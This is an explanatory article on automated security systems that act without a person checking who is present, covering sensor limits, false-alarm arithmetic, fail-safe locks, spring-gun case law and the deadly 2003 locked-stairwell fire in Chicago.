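# Automated security systems that act without checking who is present: how they fail and who is accountable

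## What these systems sense, decide and do

An automated security system is a device, or a network of devices, that senses an event in a physical place, applies a rule to it, and then acts on the people there or summons armed people. The rule may be fixed, such as sounding an alarm whenever a light beam is broken, or it may be a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort camera images into categories such as "weapon" and "no weapon". The system may lock a door, sound a siren, order someone to leave a shop, release pepper spray or place a call that brings police with drawn guns. Examples include spring guns, which fire at whoever disturbs a wire, and the cameras some schools use to look for firearms.

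*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) gives a narrower definition for police work: a computer-based system that takes input from unattended sensors, determines by algorithm that a crime has happened or is about to happen, and then responds. Much of this also applies to private locks and gates, where nobody attends the sensor and the response follows from a rule. But these devices don't need a computer, since a wire and a spring can be enough, and many of the people they stop have broken no law.

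Owners have sound reasons to install automated security systems, since guards are expensive and get tired. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, point out that a single operator in a monitoring centre may watch dozens of video streams, and attention drops after a fairly short time. A sensor works at the same level all night, but it lacks most of the information a guard would gather before acting.

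### Four questions a guard would ask

A guard checking a dark corridor has to work out whether anyone is there, who they are, what they are doing, and whether to respond. Common security devices perform very different parts of this task.

| Device | Is anyone there? | Who is it? | What are they doing? | Is action needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip wire | Something pulled the wire | No answer | No answer | No answer |
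| Light beam | Something blocked the beam | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Card reader | Someone presented a card | Whose card it is, not who holds it | Asking to enter | No answer |
| Face matcher | A face is in view | A likely name, if the face is on file | No answer | No answer |
| Gun detector | Usually, since someone tends to be holding the object | No answer | Perhaps carrying a weapon; not why | No answer |

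Wires and beams respond to physical disturbance. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a manual for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes fence wires that register a sideways push, whether from a climber or from a sheet of plywood in a high wind. An infrared beam triggers an alarm when something blocks it for longer than a set time. The delay filters out a single bird, though a flock may still set off the alarm. At best, such devices achieve presence detection, which means they register that a person is there but not who it is or why they came.

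Cameras can do more, depending on how much detail they capture. The same manual distinguishes detection (an object is in view), classification (the object is human or not) and identification (it is this particular human). On a target one foot wide, detection takes 2 to 3 pixels, classification 6 to 9, and identification 10 to 16, but higher resolution cannot show what the person intends.

SecurityInfoWatch's *NIST creates new challenges for HSPD-12 access systems* lists the usual grounds for trusting a person at a door: something you have (a card), something you know (a PIN) and something you are (a fingerprint or a face). A system that relies on the card alone admits whoever carries it. NIST (2009), the US standards institute, warned that many access systems in federal buildings did not assure the cardholder's identity, and that people could easily clone or counterfeit the cards.

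Face matchers come closer to identifying who is present. Most of them, as NIST explains, compare the face in view with every enrolled face, sort the similarity scores, and return the candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. A match therefore means that two images are alike, but it doesn't show whether the person belongs on a shop's watchlist or intends to steal.

Weapon detectors can recognize an object without recognizing how it is being used. Dumitru and Spînu trained their detector on a single class, "weapon", which includes pistols, rifles, knives and baseball bats, because they considered a weapon's presence more important in surveillance than its type. They also trained it on pictures of smartphones, wallets, banknotes and cards to teach it what to ignore. Even a perfect detector of this kind would respond to a boy carrying a bat to baseball practice. Colledanchise (2021), in *Address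 Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots*, describes a hypothetical case in which a police drone enters an abandoned building where a man and a woman are playing airsoft, a game with replica guns. The drone's camera picks up the woman shooting a rifle at the man, and the drone fires its Taser at her.

The last column of the table is blank for every device. The owner who set the lock or the gun answered that column's question before anyone arrived, by deciding that whatever triggered the sensor would warrant the response.

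### From sensor to action

In its full form, the chain runs from sensor to rule to alert to human reviewer to action. Nuclear sites treat the reviewer as essential. "Detection without assessment is not considered detection," Bowen and colleagues write, because wind, wildlife and puddles all set off alarms. NRC's *Intrusion Alarm Assessment* lists the ways to check an alarm: cameras with instant playback of the moment it went off, officers in guard towers, or officers who walk to the spot. Sandia National Laboratories (2024), which designs such perimeters, likewise distinguishes the sensor's detection from the operator's judgement that a threat exists.

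Few shops or schools can staff a site that way, and many systems involve fewer human checks. Hartzog and colleagues use the red-light camera to show how far this can go. The camera photographs a car, software looks up the number plate, and a printer produces the fine, with at most a cursory human check. They propose a rule of conservation, under which whoever automates one stage should deliberately keep human slowness and discretion in another. They argue that lawmakers wrote many laws assuming officers would sometimes let people off, and that a machine that enforces every breach changes what those laws do.

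These systems can fail at sensing, deciding or acting, and the remedy depends on which step failed. The familiar failure is wrong detection, where the system reports a threat that doesn't exist (a false positive) or misses a real one (a false negative). Better sensors and training data help with both.

More accurate sensors do not help when the detection is correct but the rule does not fit the case. A homeowner who comes back early and walks past the motion sensor really has moved. The NRC calls this a nuisance alarm, meaning that the equipment detected what it was designed to detect but the cause was not a security threat. Bowen and colleagues reserve "false alarm" for alarms that the equipment itself produces through poor design, bad maintenance or a failed part. Police forces and vendors usually call both kinds false alarms, which hides the fact that a more accurate sensor would prevent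 only some of them.

Other failures come after the alert. Sometimes nobody can stop the action. A spring gun fires as soon as someone trips its wire, and a slower device is no better if the person it has caught can't reach the only off switch. Sometimes a correction is made but doesn't reach the people acting on the alert. At Kenwood High School in Maryland in 2025, police handcuffed a student over an alert that reviewers had already cancelled.

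### Why most alerts can be wrong

Vendors often describe a detector by the share of threats it catches. Someone on the receiving end of an alert needs a different number, the precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = right alerts ÷ (right alerts + wrong alerts)

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the thing sought occurs among everything the system examines. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

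precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Suppose a security system makes 1,000,000 observations, 10 of which contain a real threat. It detects 99% of threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless observations, so it raises about 10 correct alerts and 1,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. Precision is this low without any fault in the system, because harmless observations outnumber threats by 100,000 to one. A video camera recording 30 pictures a second reaches a million observations in a little over nine hours.

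This is why precision measured in a laboratory is a poor guide to precision in use. Dumitru and Spînu report that their weapon detector had 94.3% precision and found 90.2% of weapons. But about four in five of their test images contained a weapon (all but 444 of 2,191). In a school corridor almost none would, so the same detector's precision would be far lower.

For a face matcher, the chance of a false match also depends on the length of the watchlist. A stranger avoids a false match only if every comparison scores below the threshold. If each comparison produces a false match with probability *m* and the list holds *N* faces, the stranger's chance of a false match under the standard simplified model is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*. With an error rate of one in a million per comparison and 10,000 faces on the list, the chance is about 1% for each stranger who walks in. Some algorithms do not score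 faces one by one, and NIST holds that only direct trials can measure their error.

Burglar alarm calls provide rare data on how these systems perform in ordinary use. The Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms* reports that monitoring companies made about 13,000 burglar alarm calls in 2023. Officers tied fewer than 4% of them to a crime that led to an arrest or a written report, though the true share could be a little higher because some burglars may have fled and left nothing to report. Most of the calls were made because an owner or employee had tripped a sensor. Seattle's police no longer respond to a sensor activation alone and now require audio, video, a panic alarm or an eyewitness. Sue Rahr, then the police chief, said a depleted force could not prioritize calls that were so unlikely to involve a crime. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle Police*, the alarm company Washington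 Alarm agreed that false alarms were a problem but would have liked to study it with the police before the change.

Whether a system is justified depends as much on the action that follows an alert as on the error rate, so low precision alone doesn't rule a system out. At 1% precision, each justified response comes with about a hundred unjustified ones, so responding makes sense only if the harm averted by the justified response is more than about a hundred times the harm done by each unjustified one. When the threat is a gunman, having a reviewer look at a screen easily meets that test. Sending armed officers to confront a teenager may not, and having the machine itself fire a shot almost never will.

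### What a stricter threshold costs

The obvious way to reduce wrong alerts is to require stronger evidence before raising an alert. The first row below repeats the worked example, and the other rows use invented rates to show the usual direction of change.

| Threshold | Threats detected | False positive rate | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Threats missed (of 10) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
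| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.01% | 8 | 100 | 2 | 7% |
| Highest | 50% | 0.001% | 5 | 10 | 5 | 33% |

At the strictest setting, two in three alerts are still false and half the threats go undetected. Dumitru and Spînu measured a similar trade-off in fire and smoke detection. On 4,306 still images, stricter filters cut the false alarm rate from 19.4% to 8.9%, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. That meant roughly 210 fewer false alarms and roughly 830 more missed fires. A stricter limit on their face matcher lowered correct identification from about 97% to 83% with no benefit, because the looser setting had already rejected every stranger in the test.

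Waiting for more evidence worked much better. When the fire detector had to find the same flame or smoke in several consecutive video frames, false alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, and the system missed only 1 of 24 real fires. The test was small, and confirmation takes time that an emergency may not allow. Confirmation also removes only intermittent errors. The same researchers tested software that read number plates by voting across frames, and it could not correct a plate that it misread in nearly every frame. Confirmation would likewise not prevent a false alarm over an object that looks like a gun from every angle.

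### Who can intervene

A system has a human in the loop if it acts only after a person approves, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. In the third case, no human takes part once the device is armed. The terms come from the debate on military weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces definitions of all three to a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and argues that the US Department of Defense should stop using the terms. DiNapoli objects that the label depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The terms also set no standard for how much the human must contribute.

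Both complaints apply to civilian security. A clerk who approves each gun alert is in the loop for the call to the police, but not for what the officers do when they arrive. An article in The Conversation distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that a weapon follows, from the "firing loop". The owner of a spring gun has full control over the rules but can't decide whether it fires at a particular person.

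Slides on face recognition by Grother, a NIST researcher, draw a similar distinction between "investigation", where the software returns candidates for a person to review, and "lights out" use, where the software's result is accepted without review. In his example, an investigator may look through eight ranked candidates, while a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top one, which scored 3.142. The same matcher can be used either way, so the harm a mistake will do cannot be predicted from its accuracy alone. Having a reviewer also does not guarantee that results are properly checked. Research finds that reviewers can come to trust the machine too much or, after many wrong alerts, to ignore it.

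### When the power fails

Every system also needs a state to default to when it stops working. An electric lock that loses power unlocks if it is fail-safe and stays locked if it is fail-secure. The names are easy to misunderstand because both normally describe whether the door is locked from the outside, not whether people inside can leave, as *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a bulletin of the US National Institutes of Health, explains. iDigHardware (2023), a website on door hardware and building codes, gives the example of an ordinary exit door with a push bar, where pushing the bar retracts the latch and opens the door. A fail-secure lock on the outside need not prevent this.

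Fail-secure locks are more common on doors where the lock controls only entry, according to iDigHardware (2022). A fail-safe lock on an outer door would let anyone into the building during a power cut. Electric strikes, the powered catches in a door frame, must be fail-secure on fire doors. The dangerous locks are those that affect the way out, including electromagnetic locks, delayed-exit locks and the controlled exits of some hospital wards. Model building codes typically require these to release when the fire alarm sounds, when the power fails, or both. According to NIH, some high-security doors also stay locked from the inside unless a person scans a credential.

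Both labels describe what happens when the power or the door controller fails. A controller that has power but follows a bad rule can keep either kind of lock shut.

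## Spring guns and the law on unattended force

Courts worked out most of the rules on unattended force in cases about spring guns, which are loaded firearms with a wire running from the trigger to a door or across a path. English landowners set them against poachers, along with man-traps, whose steel jaws snapped shut on the leg of anyone who stepped on them. The Museum of Cornish Life's *Museum Research* (2025) dates the use of man-traps mostly to between 1770 and the 1820s.

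### How England came to ban them

In *Ilott v. Wilkes* (1820), a man went into a wood to gather nuts although he knew that its owner had hidden nine or ten spring guns there. He stepped on a wire, and a gun wounded him badly. The Court of King's Bench refused him damages because he had known of the danger and accepted it. The judges had to address the maxim that nobody may do indirectly what the law forbids him to do directly, since no owner could lawfully have shot a man for gathering nuts. Justice Holroyd held that the maxim did not apply, because a trespasser who knows about the guns fires the gun himself. Justice Best argued from necessity. An owner who is present must first ask a trespasser to leave, then try to push him out, and may not use a dangerous weapon. An absent owner cannot match his force to the trespasser's resistance, so Best thought such an owner could rely only on fear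 of the gun.

In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), a case about a man who put out poisoned meal for his neighbour's trespassing fowls, Justice Sherman of the Supreme Court of Connecticut answered Holroyd in detail. He wrote that the trespasser means only to trespass and hopes to escape the gun, while the man who set it means to injure whoever treads on the wire. Sherman compared the man who sets a gun to an owner who announces that he will stand in his hundred-acre field and shoot any trespasser, and then does so. That trespasser also had warning, yet the shooting was admittedly illegal under English law. Sherman added that if knowing the risk amounted to consent, a state could justly hang people for every offence, since anyone can avoid the penalty by obeying the law.

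Parliament had already acted by then. According to Hansard (the record of parliamentary debates), the MP Charles Tennyson told the House of Commons in 1825 that he knew of scarcely one case in which a spring gun had hit a poacher. Two years later Charles Barclay, who set guns on his own land, said that the first person to trip one was his under-keeper, who was running after a woodcock. The man fell and lay still, waiting to die, until he found that he was unhurt because Barclay had ordered the shot taken out without telling him. Hansard also records the view of Robert Peel, the home secretary, that the guns mostly hit innocent people or the keepers who had set them.

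Defenders valued the guns for the fear they caused. Sir John Shelley said that he never set any and only put up a board claiming that he had. Lord Blandford predicted that without the guns, armed keepers would fight poachers at night, causing far more suffering than the occasional accident. William Duncombe pointed out that smaller landowners could not afford twenty or thirty gamekeepers. Fear may also help explain who got shot. If poachers avoid a wood known for its guns, the people left to tread on the wires are staff and people who are lost or forgetful. Barclay's experience only partly fits this explanation, since he said that poachers kept visiting his woods and came to no harm. Peel expected some increase in crime but voted for the ban, which the Commons sent on to its next stage by 104 votes to 42.

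The bill at first covered woods and plantations. The House of Lords extended it to every place except houses, and the Commons then limited that exception to the hours from sunset to sunrise, as Hansard shows. Peel supported a further exception for market gardeners whose walls were seven feet high, arguing that nobody climbs such a wall by accident, but the Commons rejected it by 40 votes to 23. The Act of 1827 made it a crime to set a spring gun or man-trap with intent to inflict grievous bodily harm, except at night in a dwelling to protect it. Parliament re-enacted the offence in 1861 with the same exception.

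*Bird v. Holbrook* (1828) was decided after the Act but concerned an earlier shooting. Holbrook grew expensive tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his home. After a thief took flowers and roots worth £20, he set a spring gun there without posting a notice. Bird, aged nineteen according to Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, climbed in to recover a stray peafowl, and the gun wounded him above the knee. The Court of Common Pleas held Holbrook liable. Best, by then its chief justice, could distinguish *Ilott* because Bird had no warning. Justice Burrough returned to the maxim, saying, as quoted in *Bird v Holbrook*, that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly." That reasoning should make notice irrelevant, but lawyers read the two cases together as making it decisive. In *Hooker v. Miller* (1873), an Iowa court summarized English law that way before holding a vineyard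 owner liable to a man who had come to steal grapes.

### The shotgun in the farmhouse

Bertha Briney inherited an Iowa farmhouse that stood empty from 1957. Over the next ten years intruders broke its windows and carried off household goods. She and her husband Edward boarded up the house, posted signs against trespassing and complained to the sheriffs of two counties. In June 1967 they fixed a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to leg height at Bertha's suggestion. Nobody could see the gun from outside, and the couple posted no warning of it.

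Five weeks later Marvin Katko, who worked at a petrol station, broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the blast tore away much of his right leg above the ankle, including part of the shinbone. He spent 40 days in hospital and about a year in a cast, and the leg healed shorter than before. Katko pleaded guilty to a minor theft charge and was fined $50 and paroled from a 60-day jail sentence. He sued the Brineys, and a local jury awarded him $20,000 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages. His medical bills and lost earnings came to less than $3,600, so most of the actual damages must have been for pain and lasting disability.

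In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award. Chief Justice Moore approved the trial judge's instruction that owners may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or cause great bodily injury, even against a trespasser who is breaking the law. The exceptions were violent felonies, felonies punishable by death and trespassers who endanger life. Nobody lived in the farmhouse, so the trespasser had not endangered anyone's life. The court did not decide whether punitive damages were proper, because the Brineys' lawyers had not raised the point at trial, so the $10,000 punitive award is a poor precedent.

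Justice Larson dissented, arguing that the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to injure an intruder or only to scare one, as they claimed. He would have let owners of buildings that hold valuable property use devices meant to repel intruders without seriously injuring them, subject to liability for careless installation. But he accepted strict liability on open land, where the owner has little to lose and a child might wander in. His case for the Brineys was weak on the facts, because Edward Briney had loaded the gun with a live shell and admitted hiding it to keep the element of surprise, so it could not scare anyone until it fired.

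The jury's verdict had caused a public outcry, and Iowa's legislature narrowly defeated a bill to authorize deadly force in defence of property. But under a later law, the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017), anyone who sets a spring gun or trap that is intended for people and can cause serious injury commits an aggravated misdemeanour, even if no one is hurt. The section has no exception for homes at night.

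### What the owner could do if present

The Iowa court relied on section 85 of the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of American law on civil wrongs. It says that an owner may not use a machine to inflict death or serious harm that he could not lawfully inflict in person. Posting a warning makes no difference, because an owner who was present could not make a shooting lawful by announcing it first. American law thus dropped the distinction based on notice that had decided *Ilott*.

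Under the same rule, an owner who could lawfully have shot the intruder himself is not liable when the gun does it. But section 85 of the Restatement (Second), the later edition, sets a stricter test for an absent owner. Someone who is present can rely on a reasonable belief that an intruder is dangerous, even a mistaken one, while an absent owner has a defence only if, in fact, the intruder was dangerous or intended one of certain serious crimes.

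Don Ceballos tried to use the permissive side of the rule as a defence to a criminal charge. He lived alone above a garage in San Anselmo, California, and kept about $2,500 worth of property in the garage, where he sometimes slept. Thieves took some of his tools in March 1970. In May he found pry marks on the garage door, and the next day he mounted a loaded .22 pistol inside, wired to fire when the door opened a few inches. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 16 and 15 returned to the garage, which they had tried to enter before. The elder, Stephen, forced the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and the judge put him on probation.

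Ceballos argued that he could lawfully have shot a burglar if he had been at home. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld his conviction and refused to bring the civil rule into criminal law. Justice Burke reasoned from four premises.

1. A deadly device endangers people who have done nothing wrong, such as children, firefighters and police officers. Earlier cases bore this out. *Katko* lists a policeman who died opening the unlocked front door of a shoe repair shop, and a boy whom a gun killed at the window of a chili stand.
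2. A person on the spot may see that deadly force is unnecessary, whereas mechanical devices are "without mercy or discretion" and give no warning.
3. Life ranks above property. An owner may therefore use deadly force only against a crime that threatens death or serious injury, and a burglary of an empty building does not.
4. Criminal law has to tell people what they may do before they do it. The civil rule cannot, because whether setting the gun was a crime would depend on who happened to open the door.

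The last premise is the reason for treating criminal cases differently. Suppose two neighbours wire identical pistols to identical doors. An armed robber opens one door and a firefighter opens the other. Under the civil rule the first owner has a defence and the second has none, although they did the same thing. That difference may be tolerable in deciding who should pay for an injury, but it makes little sense in deciding who deserves punishment.

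Burke added that Ceballos would have lost even under the civil rule. California defined burglary so broadly that it covered walking into a shop intending to steal, and Burke wrote that it would be absurd to let a store detective kill someone for that. On this point the court was stricter than the Restatement, which allowed deadly force to stop someone from breaking into a dwelling. Burke saw no danger to life that could justify the shot, because nobody was there except the two boys.

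### The economic case for some spring guns

Richard Posner, a law professor who later became a federal judge, opposed settling spring gun cases by a flat rule. In *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest*, Posner (1971) treated *Bird v. Holbrook* as a conflict between two useful activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl. The gun may have been the cheapest way to protect the tulips when there was little policing, but it also made the birds costlier to keep because owners could not safely go after strays. Posner looked for the rule that would maximize the combined value of the two activities, minus the cost of injuries and precautions. Either a total ban or unlimited permission would ignore one side's losses. He preferred to ask whether the particular device was reasonable, given the value of the property, the cost of other protection, the chance that innocent people would stray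 in, the warning given and how deadly the device was.

This approach has a clear advantage over the civil rule because a court would judge the decision to set the gun, and so would treat the two neighbours with identical pistols alike. The *Ceballos* court cited the article as a dissenting view on the civil rule but did not discuss it.

Posner's test would not obviously have helped either Briney or Ceballos. If a serious shooting counts as a loss of $1 million (an invented figure) and the theft of Ceballos's $2,500 of property was otherwise certain, the gun was worth setting only if its chance of shooting someone was below 1 in 400. It shot someone within two days. A defender of spring guns could argue that an intruder's injury should count for less than an innocent person's. They could also argue that each gun deters many thefts elsewhere, though that depends on thieves knowing that such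 guns are in use, and both men hid theirs.

The parliamentary debates contain other replies to the economic case, made long before anyone put it in economic terms. Tennyson accepted that guns were cheaper than gamekeepers but objected that the landowner kept the saving while other people were injured or killed. Making owners compensate their victims would meet only part of that objection, because the dead cannot be compensated. Tennyson also argued that poachers whom the guns kept out of one estate would go to a neighbour's. If so, an owner's gain overstates the gain to society, because some of the theft has only moved. Paulet Mildmay, an opponent of the ban, produced figures showing more criminal committals in counties without spring guns. Barclay replied that much of Suffolk did without them, and that the largest estates in Norfolk were secure without them. Neither comparison allowed for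 other differences between the places, so the size of the deterrent effect remained unknown.

Shelley's board raises a further difficulty. If fear is what keeps trespassers away, a false notice protects the pheasants without injuring anyone. Such bluffs may stop working once no one sets real guns, but a society can pay for safer deterrents, such as watchmen or, today, cameras and alarms. Courts applying Posner's test can weigh those alternatives, and should approve fewer deadly devices as the alternatives become cheaper.

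### Testing the argument on a machine that can see

Spring guns could not tell a burglar from a firefighter, but a machine that could would not necessarily be lawful. In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) used *Katko* to ask whether an owner may have a security robot seriously injure or kill thieves. His example was a new robot from Turing and Segway Robotics, which its makers advertised for patrolling, detecting objects, sending alerts and collecting evidence. In one demonstration video, two robots approach a man in a hood and sunglasses who is looking through the windows of a building. He runs, and a drone follows him.

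*Katko* does not prohibit a robot that only watches, alerts and records, because the decision concerns force that can kill or maim. An owner who armed the robot to shoot thieves would be in the Brineys' position. Better cameras would not change that, because the theft would still not threaten anyone's life. The person on camera might also be a tenant who has lost his keys rather than a thief.

Better sensing most weakens the premise about danger to the innocent. A modern device could hold fire when it detects a child or a uniform, and a face matcher could avoid shooting the people who live in the house, though it would not protect a lost child whose face is not on file. Real threats are also so rare that even an accurate device could shoot mostly harmless people. Suppose an armed device encounters 200 harmless strangers a year, correctly holds fire for 99% of them, and encounters one dangerous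 intruder every five years. Over those five years it would shoot ten harmless people and at most one dangerous one. No court is likely to accept that record in a gun, though in an alarm it would only be a nuisance.

The complaint about warning is easier to answer. Tennyson complained that a notice board was useless at night or to people who could not read. A loudspeaker can order someone to stop and give them time to leave, although this still fails if the person is deaf, drunk or does not understand the language. Under section 85, announcing deadly force gives an owner no extra right to use it. But a warning will probably make most intruders leave, so there will be fewer occasions for force.

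Discretion is harder to automate. A camera can detect some of what a guard would notice, such as raised hands or the absence of a weapon, and a device could adjust its response, but it would still be applying a rule written before anyone came to the door. More accurate detection would not supply mercy, which means sparing a person whom one has a right to hurt. A remote operator who watches the camera and decides whether to fire could exercise both discretion and mercy, but would be in much the same legal position as an owner standing in the room, with no right to shoot a thief who threatens nobody. The live camera also removes the excuse that Best offered in *Ilott*, that an absent owner has no protection except terror. With a camera, the owner can see and speak to a trespasser from miles away and call the police.

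The law ranks life above property, however accurately a sensor identifies trespassers. In 1825, Tennyson asked the Commons to imagine a machine that could distinguish the mischievous trespasser from everyone else. Its owner would still be guilty, he argued, because he had no right to kill that trespasser with his own hand. In his view, harm to innocent people aggravated an act that was already a crime. The same reasoning applies to Stephen at the garage door. A perfect classifier would have identified him as an unarmed teenage burglar at an empty building, and the law gave Ceballos no right to shoot such a burglar.

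The objection about luck also still applies, though less strongly. Accurate sensing makes a tragic result rarer, but under the civil rule the owner's guilt would still depend on whether the machine happened to be right that night. A known error rate gives courts a better basis for judgment, because they can ask whether it was reckless to arm a device that makes that many mistakes. A ban on setting the device, as in Iowa, avoids the problem.

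The strongest remaining case for an armed machine is an occupied home at night where an intruder threatens the people inside. The English exception covers dwellings at night, and section 85 would excuse the owner if the danger was real. A sensor that can distinguish an attacker from a returning teenager would matter a great deal here. But an alarm that wakes the residents may let a person decide whether to use force.

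These cases give owners much more freedom to use less harmful devices. Section 85 concerns force intended or likely to kill or seriously injure, and Iowa's criminal ban applies to traps that can cause serious injury. An owner who uses a siren, a locked gate or perhaps pepper spray only has to show that the force was reasonable, provided it does not cause the serious injury the owner meant to avoid.

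## Locked doors that trap people in an emergency

A locked door is far less violent than a spring gun, and owners have better reasons for installing one. Shops lock their back exits to stop thieves from carrying goods out through them. Office managers lock stairwell doors so that one tenant's visitors can't use the stairs to enter another tenant's rooms. Care homes lock wards because a resident with dementia may wander into traffic or out into the cold, and could die if a door failed to lock.

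These locks respond to a key, a card or an authorised thumbprint, none of which indicates whether the building is on fire. Fire codes therefore set separate rules for entry and exit. Owners can largely decide whom to keep out, but they need special permission to lock anyone in.

### How an electrically locked door should release

The best-known American rules are in NFPA 101, the Life Safety Code of the National Fire Protection Association. One state's Office of the State Fire Marshal reprinted the relevant passages in a notice during the COVID-19 pandemic, after health-care facilities asked about using controlled doors to protect against the virus. The code forbids any lock on a health-care building's exit routes that requires a key or tool to open from the inside, with five exceptions. One exception is the access-controlled egress door, which an electric lock holds shut until it is released.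 The lock must be fail-safe, and the code requires several separate ways to release it.

| What NFPA 101 requires | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| A sensor on the inside unlocks the door when someone approaches | The person has no card, no free hand or no idea how the lock works |
| The door unlocks if the sensor or the lock's control system loses power | Fire burns through a cable, or the sensor goes dead |
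| A button marked "PUSH TO EXIT", 40 to 48 inches above the floor and within 60 inches of the door | The sensor misses someone, who then has to find another release quickly |
| The button cuts power to the lock directly, without going through the electronics | The controller crashes or follows a bad rule |
| After the button is pressed, the lock stays open for at least 30 seconds | The door relocks before the rest of a group gets through |
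| The fire alarm, sprinklers or fire detectors unlock the door until someone resets the system by hand | Smoke blinds the sensor, or the alarm stops and the door relocks with people still inside |
| Emergency lighting on the inside (older doors are exempt) | Darkness hides the button |

The rule about cutting power directly matters because a shared controller can disable both the sensor and the button. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensor misses one person in 100 and the button fails one time in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail together one time in 10,000. But if both devices work through the same controller, and it crashes one time in 500, the door will stay shut at least that often, however good the sensor and the button are. Fire makes shared failures more likely because it can damage the wiring and power supply and make it hard to see, all at once.

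The code's one concession to security is that manual alarm handles need not unlock the door, because otherwise anyone could get through it by pulling one.

### Fifteen seconds as a compromise

Another exception is the delayed-egress lock, which lets everyone out after a delay. Under NFPA 101, pushing on the door for up to three seconds sets off an alarm and starts a countdown that nobody can cancel. The door unlocks after 15 seconds, or 30 if the local authority agrees, and a sign must explain this. It unlocks immediately if the sprinklers or fire detectors activate or the power fails.

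This gives a shop a siren and a little time to send someone to the back door. On a ward, a nurse walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover about 22 metres before the door opens, enough in a small unit but not in a long corridor. Some psychiatric and dementia wards go further and keep the exit locked, relying on staff who carry the means to open it.

The delay is appealing because nobody has to work out who is pushing on the door. A thief and a frightened customer both wait 15 seconds, unless a fire detector cancels the delay. This works for fires, where waiting could kill, but in an emergency that no detector registers, such as an attack or a crush, people must wait the full 15 seconds, which is dangerous when a crowd is pressing from behind.

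### The stairwell in Chicago

One of the best-documented failures of locked doors involved no electronics. At the Cook County Administration Building, a 37-storey office block in Chicago, the stairwell doors opened freely from the office side but locked automatically behind anyone who went through, and opening them from the stairs required a key.

At about 5 pm on Friday 17 October 2003, a fire started in a storage closet on the 12th floor of the Cook County Administration Building. James Lee Witt Associates' *Cook County Administration Building Fire Review*, commissioned by the governor of Illinois, reconstructs what followed from interviews, security video and emergency calls. Guards used the loudspeakers to send everyone to the stairs. People who came down the southeast stairs early got out. Those who came later met firefighters at the 12th floor, and survivors said that one firefighter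 told them to go back up. They climbed past locked doors until somebody found that the door on the 27th floor had not latched, and some people escaped through it. Smoke overcame thirteen others between the 16th and 22nd floors before they could reach that door, and six of them died.

Much of the smoke entered the stairwell because firefighters had opened the 12th-floor door to attack the fire. At 5:18 pm people there began telling emergency operators that they were locked in. One call picked up moaning and yelling while the evacuation announcement still played in the background. After about six and a half minutes the caller stopped responding. Searchers did not find the victims until about 90 minutes after the first alarm.

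The managers' plan was for guards to take master keys from the lobby, climb the stairs and unlock the doors one by one. The plan covered only the floors below a fire, and the inquiry called it "not realistic or effective". Even at an assumed pace of half a minute per floor, a guard would have needed more than 12 minutes in smoke to unlock the 25 floors above the 12th. A release wired to the fire alarm would have unlocked all the doors at 5 pm, about 18 minutes before the first caller reported being locked in.

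James Lee Witt Associates named four causes of the deaths: the lack of sprinklers, the fire department's failure to search the stairs, its opening of the 12th-floor door, and the locks. The firm believed that correcting any one of them would have prevented the deaths. The evidence about the locks is unusually direct, because the people who reached the one unlatched door lived. Sprinklers would probably have helped more, because they would have controlled the fire before anyone had to turn back. ENR's *Probe blames fire deaths on conflicting building codes* (2004) reports that a separate county inquiry also concluded that sprinklers would have saved lives.

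Anyone could enter the stairs and follow them down to the street, but the locked doors kept people from leaving the stairs partway down. The arrangement was safe only as long as nobody needed to do that. Signs on the doors said that the next exit was at the lobby, but 48% of the occupants who answered the inquiry's survey had not known that the doors would lock behind them, and 80% had not known the evacuation plan. The managers had promised drills every three months but had not held them.

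### Who paid and what changed

The lawsuits ended in settlements, so no jury decided how much the locks had contributed. The county and six other defendants agreed to pay $25.3 million shortly before a trial was due to begin (Higgins, *Victims to get $25 million after high-rise Ill. fire*). The county's share was $9 million. Three more defendants brought the total to $100 million, for six bereaved families and 16 injured people (Consulting-Specifying Engineer, *Chicago, county, firms to pay $100 million to settle suits*). The City of Chicago's share was the largest, at $50 million. Of this, $15 million was to come from the city's own funds and $35 million from four insurers, subject to the city council's approval (Insurance Journal, 2008).

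The owner of the building with the locked doors paid about 9% of the total, while the city, which ran the fire department, paid half. These amounts are a poor measure of fault because they also reflect insurance cover and each side's fear of a trial. But they fit the view of the families' lawyers, who, Higgins reported, considered the city one of the most blameworthy defendants.

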